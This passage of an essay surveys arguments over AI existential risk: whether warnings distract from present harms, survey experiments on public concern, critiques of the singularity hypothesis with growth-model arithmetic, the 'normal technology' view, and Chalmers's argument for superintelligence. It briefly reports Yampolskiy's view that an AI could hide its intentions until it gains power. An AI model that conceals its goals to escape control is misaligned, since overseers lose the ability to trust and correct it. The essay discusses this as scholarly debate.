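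If expectations have this power, the predictions are harder to dismiss as fantasy. O'Sullivan says that the future "narrows to match the prediction" because the prediction attracted resources. If he is right and the money can bring superintelligence about, people who worry about it are worrying about something under construction. If no amount of money will produce it, the spending is a waste and may do harm, but there will be no superintelligence to fear. A critic can argue that money can produce superintelligence or that it can't, but not both.

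O'Sullivan mostly avoids the difficulty by proposing measures that he says do not depend on whether AGI arrives. He would let workers take part in decisions about the algorithms that manage them. He also suggests requiring developers to demonstrate safety before deployment and limiting the most dangerous research through international agreements. These last two measures are close to what many people who fear superintelligence want.

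### The distraction argument

The distraction argument is that attention to hypothetical future harms reduces attention to present ones. Its best-known statement is a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes the editors' view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

O'Sullivan's examples of present harms include handheld devices that time the movements of Amazon's warehouse workers, and the psychological trauma that content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, suffer from the material they view. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* mentions an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two critics of the technology industry, for the view that the story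 of a machine takeover diverts regulators' attention from the concentration of economic and computing power.

The argument needs some reason to think one worry displaces another. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats*, take one from the psychologist Elke Weber, who holds that people have a finite pool of worry. Fear of a film villain such as Skynet may use up too much of it. But the neglected problem in their account is climate change. If they are right, fear of superintelligence could distract people from climate change even if it does not reduce their concern about biased software.

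Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuild the argument from articles and interviews. According to their first premise, talk of existential risk, by which they mean mainly human extinction, has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they advocate self-regulation.
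- It lets AI companies frame that debate around future risks.
- It leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.

The other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from those harms.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that warnings about extinction caused the rise. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the faster development then made people worry. Executives are also prominent in the debate, but they have dominated policy debates in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually played down their products' risks.

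There is little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

Google's apology shows how a company reacts to embarrassment, which is a poor guide to what its lobbyists discuss with officials. The veto is better evidence, because the governor blocked a bill about catastrophe that the legislature had passed, while acting on present harms. The reconstruction also requires critics to prove too much. It lists four effects together, but critics need to establish only one of them and show that it caused neglect.

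The premise linking these effects to distraction has a different weakness, since attention to extinction need not reduce attention to present harms. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some choices between the two remain. Someone who cares about bias may want developers to remove prejudice from the training data, while someone who fears extinction may think this does nothing about the main danger.

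### Experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on ordinary people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Participants saw five headlines with short lead texts about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, depending on their treatment group. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content.

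Participants gave three ratings relevant to the distraction claim: how capable AI is of causing a harm, how likely the harm is within ten years, and how significant it would be if it occurred. The table gives the average change in each rating among people who saw the existential headlines, compared with the control group.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
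| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
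| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

(The P values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by luck alone.)

The headlines raised fears of catastrophe, as one would expect, but they did not reduce the belief that AI can cause immediate harm. In the first study, they increased it. Participants in the third study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

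Only one result supports the critics. In the second study, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly misses significance after the adjustment. The third study was larger and did not find this fall. Judging from its unadjusted P value of 0.45, its result is compatible with a change between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, but not with a fall of 0.42. Participants in the second study rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them, but despite this difference the larger study gives little reason to believe the fall is real.

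A bigger problem is that participants rated each risk separately, so they could give extinction and biased hiring software 9 out of 10 each, whereas a minister with time for only one bill has to choose. The earlier studies also asked participants to rank risks, which comes closer to a real choice, but the published test of distraction uses the separate ratings. A few headlines in a survey are also far less exposure than years of news coverage. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". This claim is more cautious than the paper's title and fits the evidence better.

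Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give another reason to doubt that the public is being distracted. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and report that the results support this. If they are right, talk of extinction is a poor way to distract voters, though it might still distract officials and donors.

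### Funding, expertise and legislation

Swoboda and colleagues also cite data on public attention from 2023, when a series of warnings about extinction followed the release of GPT-4 in March. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after that spring, as did searches for several critics of present harms, though searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell. In a statistical model of the same data, most estimated effects of public interest in extinction were near zero, but that interest was associated with fewer searches about copyright and more about the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software.

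The grants support the same conclusion. The Ford Foundation gave the League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year.

This is weak evidence, as the person who collected it admitted, and that person works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction. ChatGPT had made every topic in AI more popular, so interest in bias might have grown even faster without the warnings. The model was meant to allow for this, but it relied on assumptions its maker did not believe were accurate. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so a change of priorities in the spring might not have appeared by August. The figures also leave out how much money went to work on extinction over the same period, so critics of present harms could have received more money but a smaller share of the total.

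The critics' claim is mainly about how officials spend their time, whom they consult and which bills they drop. Search data and experiments on the public don't measure these things, and the evidence on them is harder to interpret. Of the four roundtables on risk at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were the best place to deal with the other harms. The critics have a case if those processes failed to do so, but otherwise the summit's focus reflected a division of labour.

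*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) argues that the summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, another international effort on AI governance, gave priority to speculative catastrophes and so left a "visibility gap" around real harms. The paper reviews 167 papers and sorts the harms and risks they describe into 14 categories, including discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage. The review documents well what officials could have discussed, but it does not measure what they did discuss, or whether talk of extinction was the reason they left something out. The newest paper it covers dates from October 2023, the month before the summit.

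President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as the dangers of very large models. Swoboda and colleagues cite it to show that politicians had not forgotten present harms. O'Sullivan replies, in effect, that what matters is where the order was strict. Its most forceful duties fell on developers of the largest models, who had to share technical information with the government. He is right that listing a problem is easier than regulating it. But to show that talk of catastrophe distracted politicians from present harms, he would also need reason to think that the rules on bias would have been stricter without it, and he offers none.

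O'Sullivan's British example is better. The government committed public money and expertise to a Frontier AI Taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, with a mandate centred on extreme risks. He reports that some of its members had links to effective altruism, but he does not trace the money to show whether it came at the expense of, say, labour inspectors. Parliament had also heard the critics. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords warned that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

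As of September 2026, nobody seems to have settled whether talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of the risks of treating AI as human, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) describe the claim as contested and leave open how such talk affects agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

### Why usefulness does not settle truth

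Suppose that warnings about superintelligence do help companies to raise money. A locksmith profits from fear of burglary, but we would not estimate the number of burglaries from the locksmith's income. The commercial motive bears on how far to trust what the locksmith says, and that effect can be put in numbers:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning, if the danger is real) / P(warning, if it is not)

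If an executive would issue the warning with probability 0.9 whether or not the danger is real, the warning is not evidence either way, and a listener who thought the danger 10% likely should go on thinking so. If the executive is twice as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it is not, the odds go from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18%. The warning would count against the danger only if the executive were more likely to give it when the danger was not real, and a wish to sell AI does not obviously have that effect. So the political critics can justify ignoring what executives say about extinction, but they cannot treat a sales pitch as evidence that the danger is unreal.

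Those who make this charge also have to deal with people who have less to gain. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. O'Sullivan's partial answer is that wealthy donors who identify with effective altruism have paid for much of the research on AI risk, and that young researchers tend to work on what gets funded. If he is right, the number of papers on the subject is a bad measure of how many experts would have worried about it unpaid, and one would have to read the papers and judge their arguments.

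The other side has interests as well. Nick Clegg made the distraction argument while in charge of global affairs at Meta, a company with products to protect. He said that AI's current problems deserve our full attention, and he was sceptical of futuristic predictions. When Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, he argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as disruptive, and he cited the burden on California's AI companies. Risto Uuk, one of the philosophers who found the distraction argument largely unsupported, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. His employer is a good reason to check the argument about ChatGPT and investment, but it doesn't affect whether ChatGPT came first.

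## The charge that singularity forecasts outrun the evidence

A company with strong reasons to exaggerate may still be right, so the forecasts themselves need examining. Some sceptics who have examined them accept that people can reason about machines that do not exist yet, but think predictions of an intelligence explosion go far beyond the evidence.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. He doubts forecasts that AI systems will then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the minimum for such intelligence at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers discusses a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

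Ordinary exponential growth is too slow for most versions of this story. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and at one doubling every two years it takes twenty. Most authors therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Thorstad points out that such growth rarely lasts. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated that continued hyperbolic growth would make it infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. (It is 2026, and the population remains finite.)

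Some readers will think twenty years is already fast. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not require a thousandfold lead or a sudden arrival, so someone who rejects an intelligence explosion can still expect superintelligence to come more slowly.

### A model of self-improvement

Economists use a simple equation to study how research improves technology, and it helps to locate the disagreement. Let A be the capability of AI systems and R the research effort that goes into improving them. Then

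dA/dt = k · A^φ · R^λ

where k is a constant. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 1, a fixed research effort yields the same percentage improvement every year. If φ is below 1, the percentage shrinks as A grows, because good ideas have become harder to find. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort adds. If λ is 1, twice the research yields twice the progress. If it is below 1, the gain is smaller, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.

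While people do the research, R depends on how many of them somebody hires. If AI systems do it, R grows with A. In the simplest case R is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = k′ · A^(φ+λ)

Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1−φ−λ) times as long as the last. So progress accelerates, meaning that doublings get shorter, only if φ + λ exceeds 1.

If the sum is 1.2, each doubling takes about 87% as long as the one before, so unlimited doublings fit into about 7.7 times the length of the first. If the first takes a year, capability becomes infinite in less than eight years, so the equation must stop applying before then. If the sum is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and capability keeps growing but never becomes infinite.

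Diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion. With φ at 0.5 and λ at 0.7, ideas get harder to find, but the sum is still 1.2, above the threshold of 1. The threshold also does not determine how soon large increases arrive. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, take about 6 times as long as the first doubling when the sum is 1.2 and about 20 times as long when it is 0.8. The decelerating case therefore produces a thousandfold increase in under two years if the first doubling takes one month, while the explosive case takes nearly sixty years if the first doubling takes ten.

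### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad starts with the burden of proof. He calls a claim extraordinary if it is improbable before we look at the evidence for it, and he thinks sustained hyperbolic growth qualifies. Someone who initially gives it a 1% chance needs evidence 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, just to reach even odds, so showing that such growth is physically possible is not enough. This is correct, but it doesn't establish what the initial probability should be. Someone who starts at 20% needs evidence only four times as likely, so Thorstad has to use his other reasons to show why the initial probability should be low.

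One reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where people catch the easy fish first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%, so each dollar bought roughly half as much growth.

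Thorstad allows that AI researchers would be good at mastering a large body of knowledge, which is one of the things that slow human researchers down. But he thinks research productivity falls mainly because researchers, whether human or AI, use up the easy discoveries first. He also notes that Tom Davidson's and David Roodman's models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity. Both sides agree that φ in the equation is below 1, but they disagree about how far below.

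Thorstad's next reason is that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. He takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If p is the share of an algorithm's running time that engineers can make s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If p is 0.9, making that part ten times faster makes the whole about five times faster, and making it a thousand times faster still gives less than a tenfold gain. Thorstad expects similar obstacles outside the computer, since better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can suddenly build those thousands of times faster. This is a good argument against an explosion that lasts hours or days, but it is less reassuring about slower changes, because a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year.

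There are also physical limits. The best circuits use transistors only about ten times the diameter of an atom, engineers can push only so much energy through a chip before it overheats, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Thorstad infers that any way of improving AI will eventually meet limits of this kind. He is surely right, but the limits he describes apply to present hardware, and we can't tell from them whether growth would stop below superintelligence or far above it.

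Thorstad's most original reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Neil Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to transistor count, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, but few people believe they have.

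Whether growth is linear depends on the unit. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A program whose rating rises in a straight line therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor in each equal period, which is exponential growth. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a better measure of intelligence and says they have offered no plausible one that shows consistent exponential growth. The growth model depends on how much useful AI research a system can do, which neither Elo points nor transistor counts measure.

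### Chalmers and the first-step fallacy

Chalmers argues that greater intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad responds to the evidence for this claim. Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person and remarks that a fairly small difference between them as designers led one to design a computer and the other to design nothing important.

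Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. He also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. And Turing's machines could not design anything, so the example is no evidence about machines that design their successors.

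Thorstad's source for the first of these points is Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research for decades. Dreyfus described the first-step fallacy, the mistake of treating an early success as the first step on a path that leads to the goal. Climbing a hill, for example, does not put a person on the way to the sky. There may be an obstacle further on that the early successes did not reveal, and in that case calling them "steps" assumes what the researchers still have to show.

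The charge is fair against anyone who sees a program play good chess and concludes that a general intelligence is coming. It is weaker when programs keep succeeding in new areas, because each success removes an obstacle that a sceptic might have named. It also applies more to forecasts of an intelligence a thousand times greater than ours, which nobody has seen and which may be unreachable, than to forecasts of human-level intelligence. We know that human-level intelligence is possible because humans have it, though we don't know how to build it.

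### Bostrom, Moore's law and estimates of the returns

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* comes closer to the growth model. He divides the effort that goes into improving a system, which he calls optimization power, by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one unit of improvement:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that a system's intelligence would be easy to increase. Engineers might quickly improve the first emulation of a human brain, train a system on more text, or buy more hardware. Thorstad finds these gains plausible but too modest to support an intelligence explosion. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, he argues, and its benefits have been limited. Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight might produce superintelligence, or that systems might begin to improve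 rapidly once their general reasoning is good enough. Thorstad replies that these suggestions merely restate the hope of an explosion without giving evidence that it is likely.

The remaining argument is from history. Bostrom supposes that a roughly constant effort has been doubling the capacity of AI systems every eighteen months, which he thinks roughly matches Moore's law and advances in software. If so, recalcitrance has been falling in inverse proportion to capacity. If the AI then supplies the effort, its capacity, A, grows at a rate proportional to A². In the growth model, φ + λ is then 2, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. Thorstad reports that in Bostrom's version of the model, capacity increases a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

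Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant. The research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, according to the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been increasing, and that Bostrom's model would not even yield exponential growth.

For hardware, the figures do not support that conclusion. A doubling every two years for 43 years is an increase of about three million times. If each year's improvement, in absolute terms, grew three-million-fold while effort grew only eighteenfold, then the effort per unit of improvement fell enormously. What rose was the effort per *doubling*, and Bostrom defines recalcitrance per unit. In the growth model, these figures imply

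φ + λ ≈ 1 + 0.8λ

which is above 1 for any positive λ. If λ is 1, the sum is about 1.8 rather than Bostrom's 2. So the eighteenfold rise in effort is a real correction, but it leaves the growth hyperbolic.

This doesn't vindicate Bostrom's argument, because the calculation assumes that a chip with twice as many transistors can do twice as much research. Thorstad's better objection is that growth in hardware is not the same as growth in intelligence. If intelligence rose only linearly while effort rose eighteenfold, the effort per unit of intelligence did increase, as he says. The same figures suggest that, for doublings to keep getting shorter, machines would have to increase total research effort about fourfold for every thousandfold improvement in chips. That sounds achievable if better hardware lets a company run many more copies of an AI researcher, but much less so if researchers have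 to wait for a factory.

These numbers are too uncertain to settle the matter. They come from one industry, whose researchers were human, and a single historical series cannot separate φ from λ. Drug research suggests far lower returns. Its productivity fell about fortyfold in half a century, while the stock of known drugs grew by far less than three million times. Thorstad gives no comparable estimate for AI software, so readers have to guess whether improving AI is more like improving chips or finding drugs. His evidence justifies doubt about hyperbolic growth, but not his view that the falsity of the hypothesis should be "uncontroversial".

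### What would count against the forecasts

A more sweeping complaint is that no evidence could refute such forecasts. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asked people who fear an AI catastrophe what their testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that danger was near. He said the only answer he got was that nobody can prove a catastrophe won't happen. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he called the position of these "doomers" non-scientific and extreme.

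He is right that "you can't prove it won't happen" is a bad answer, since it also applies to an invasion from Mars. Some of the forecasts also deserve the complaint. A prediction that superintelligence will arrive can never fail unless it gives a date, because there is always more time. Good's prediction did give one, and it failed when the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine.

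*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) offers some evidence on how much of the dispute can be tested. The researchers used three language models to extract arguments about AI from 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews. Of the arguments about extinction, 26 were optimistic and 43 pessimistic. They compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, found a real disagreement in 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs, and looked for the earliest point at which the arguments in each pair diverged.

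| Where the two arguments first parted | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| What causes what | 37% |
| Forecasts | 27% |
| Present or past facts | 19% |
| Definitions | 17% |
| Moral values | 1% |

The speakers hardly ever disagreed at root about values, so evidence might be expected to help. But Truong and colleagues think it would help only with some of the questions. Researchers could test claims about the effects of regulation by experiment or simulation. On whether people can keep control of advanced AI, research can narrow the possibilities without settling the matter. They doubt that evidence can do much about whether the danger comes from human misuse or belongs to advanced AI as such. (The thousand disagreements come from just 69 arguments, and the reliability checks mostly measure how often the language models agreed with one another, so the percentages are rough.)

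One of their examples shows how a claim can become hard to refute. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that superintelligent AI cannot be controlled, and that no test can guarantee that a system is not hiding its intentions until it has gained power. He may be right, but good behaviour in tests can be evidence of safety without guaranteeing it. If he also treated good behaviour in every test as no evidence at all, only a catastrophe could provide evidence about his view.

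The claim about an intelligence explosion is easier to test, because the growth model makes predictions about the period before any explosion. If AI systems do most AI research and we have a good measure of capability, the sixth doubling of capability should take half as long as the first when φ + λ is 1.2, and twice as long when it is 0.8. If doublings kept taking longer while AI did more and more of the research, that would be strong evidence against an explosion. But capability will have grown 32-fold before the sixth doubling starts, so the result of this test could come late. Earlier evidence has to come from measuring how much AI research AI systems already do.

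### AI as normal technology

Thorstad thinks that doubts about an intelligence explosion also weaken the best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity. If growth is slower, rival projects and governments have time to react, and it is harder to explain how one system could take control of the world. Less powerful machines would have to do their damage through ordinary means such as hacking or money, and he thinks nobody has shown in enough detail how these would cause a permanent catastrophe. A more distant danger is also less urgent, because safety methods for today's systems may be useless for later ones, and later generations may be richer and better informed.

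Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, go further and offer a rival picture of the future. They mean their title as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They object that both hopeful and fearful accounts treat AI as something like a separate species.

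Their prediction relies on the difference between inventing a method and changing how people live. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the paper, Narayanan gives an example of each stage. Large language models are an invention. A code editor that uses one is an innovation, meaning a product. Diffusion then starts with early adopters who build simple apps for themselves, and continues as people adapt to what the product makes possible. Narayanan points to a big gap between models and products, and adds that tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful. A system may pass a medical exam, for example, without helping much in a hospital.

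Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind capability in areas where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations and regulators change slowly. In May 2025, they followed up with *AGI is not a milestone*, subtitled "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". A note added to *AI as Normal Technology* in September 2025 announces a companion guide, and they are expanding the essay into a book. Kapoor was still presenting the argument in early 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026).

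In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens concedes that people who see AI as a normal technology are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But oliviahelens thinks this is the wrong question, and asks instead whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. In the version on the forum LessWrong, oliviahelens also objects to inferring from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with past technologies.

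The objection is right that something can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. But part of the disagreement is over a word. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that AI may transform society as electricity did, so the remaining question is whether past technologies are a good guide to this one. People who argue about AI and jobs get stuck on the same question. Truong and colleagues classified only 23 causal disagreements on that subject, but 70% of them were about whether history is a reliable guide.

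Hospitals and courts may take decades to adopt AI, but this slow diffusion does little to rule out an intelligence explosion, which requires adoption in only one industry, the one that builds AI. The people there already understand the systems, and they need no regulator's permission to let a program write code or run an experiment. In the growth model, R could therefore rise quickly while most of the economy had barely changed. The bottlenecks in chips and experiments that Thorstad cites could still prevent an explosion, but slow adoption elsewhere adds little to his case. Diffusion matters more after an explosion, because a more capable system would still have to go through slow institutions to change medicine or law, at least if it acted only where people had chosen to use it.

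Their recommendation is also narrower than the slogan suggests. According to oliviahelens's summary, they want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, praised the essay but pointed out that its argument does not extend to laws on the harms of present AI, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

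## The philosophers' defence of reasoning about technologies that do not exist

Thorstad disputes what future machines would do, so he accepts that people can argue about it sensibly. The philosopher Rebecca Roache defended that assumption in 2008, in a reply to Nordmann's *If and Then*, which the same journal had published a year earlier. She concluded that the quarrel over speculation is a distraction, and that ethicists, scientists and others should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, which may be neither a current issue nor the one most likely to arise.

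### Ethics ahead of the technology

Roache objects to keeping speculative scenarios out of ethics mainly because science would then go ahead without ethical guidance and some of the most important ethical projects would become impossible. She uses "ethicists" to mean anyone whose job is to decide how to prepare for future science, so the restriction would apply to regulators as well as professors.

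Her point about guidance works well against Nordmann's suggestion that we ask whether a scenario supports research that somebody is funding now. When officials are deciding whether to fund the first project of a new kind, any scenario about where the research might lead fails this test, because nobody funds it yet. By the time a scenario could pass, the officials have already made their decision. Her point works less well against his position as a whole, because he wants ethicists to study what researchers promise and how funders divide the money.

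Roache also criticises Weckert and Moor, who would take precautions only against "credible" threats. This test would exclude a very unlikely disaster, even one bad enough that ordinary cost-benefit analysis could justify preparing for it. Their precautionary principle can therefore be less cautious than cost-benefit analysis, although people usually expect such a principle to be more cautious.

She sets aside two of Nordmann's charges: that speculation makes scenarios seem more probable than they are, and that it leads to unintelligible questions. She says neither is a compelling case against speculation by itself, and that the problem of unintelligibility arguably does not exist, though she does not have space to explain why.

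Roache's argument is much weaker for leaving out the charge about probability. People need some idea of how likely each topic is to matter before they can decide which is most valuable to work on. If ethicists who discuss mind-reading machines come to think the machines have a 20% chance of arriving when the real chance is 1%, they will overrate the topic twentyfold, and by following Roache's advice they will work on the wrong problem. She knows that such judgments are unreliable, since she notes that they vary with how desirable, controllable and familiar a prospect seems. So her own conclusion requires somebody to investigate the "if", as Nordmann wanted. The charge of unintelligibility matters less because it does not affect most harms.

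Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, defends speculation by drawing on the history of environmental ethics, and looks mainly at computing. She argues that it can bring out important values that people would otherwise ignore, suggest new ways to frame an issue, and let people raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask. She thinks the last of these may matter most. For example, someone who asks whether a company may switch off an uploaded customer who stops paying might go on to ask who may switch off a brain implant that a patient depends on today. The implant question is worth asking even if uploading never comes. Nordmann could answer that anyone who studied the implants directly would have reached that question sooner.

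### From AI to AI++

Neither defence gives a way to tell careful speculation from careless speculation. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggests doing so by writing the speculative claim as the conclusion of a formal argument. Anyone who rejects the conclusion then has to say which premise is false, and can see what denying that premise would commit them to.

He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is his term for superintelligence, which he defines by the comparison with a mouse mentioned earlier. The argument runs as follows, with the words "absent defeaters" attached to every line:

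1. AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these loose limits because most advocates of the singularity had predicted it within decades, and he wanted a premise that was easier to defend. (Speaking for himself in 2010, he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years but thought it more likely than not before 2100.)

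A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because the argument would then show little more than that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. But he admits in a footnote that one could class a shortage of resources either as a defeater or as a sign that the systems never had the ability. If slow chip factories, one of Thorstad's bottlenecks, count as a defeater, they could prevent an intelligence explosion and Chalmers's conclusion would still be true.

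In the emulation argument, one of his two arguments for premise 1, Chalmers reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that an emulation that behaves roughly as a brain does is an AI. Some philosophers object that the emulation would lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, because machines that act superintelligently would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. To anyone who thinks no ordinary computer program could do what a brain does, he replies that engineers could build another kind of machine that uses the same process as the brain. He finds little evidence that something non-physical affects behaviour in a way nobody could reproduce, but he does not consider the matter settled.

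The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

Premise 2 depends on "extendible" methods, meaning methods that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programming and machine learning probably qualify. Biological reproduction doesn't, because, as Chalmers notes, getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is doubtful, because even a perfect emulation of an average brain is only as intelligent as the original. Chalmers still expects emulations to help, for instance by running on faster hardware or by helping researchers learn how brains work.

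For premise 3, suppose that every AI can design a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself. After n generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. If δ is 1.1 and superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase, 49 generations are enough. The argument relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim about design ability that Thorstad later attacked. If the gains instead halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

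Another version of the argument does not require intelligence to be a single measurable thing, which some critics doubt. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and whichever one people care about. Without that link, programming ability could explode while ability in science or diplomacy stayed the same.

Some of these claims are true by definition, while others depend on how the world is:

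| Claim | Kind | What could weaken it now |
|---|---|---|
| The brain is a machine | Empirical | Signs that something non-physical affects behaviour |
| People will be able to emulate it within centuries | Empirical | Signs that behaviour depends on far more detail than anyone could record |
| An emulation would be an AI | Conceptual, if behaviour defines intelligence | Nothing |
| If evolution produced intelligence, people can do so within centuries | Empirical | Signs that evolution needed extraordinary luck |
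| AI will come from an extendible method, or soon lead to one | Empirical | Methods that stop responding to further work |
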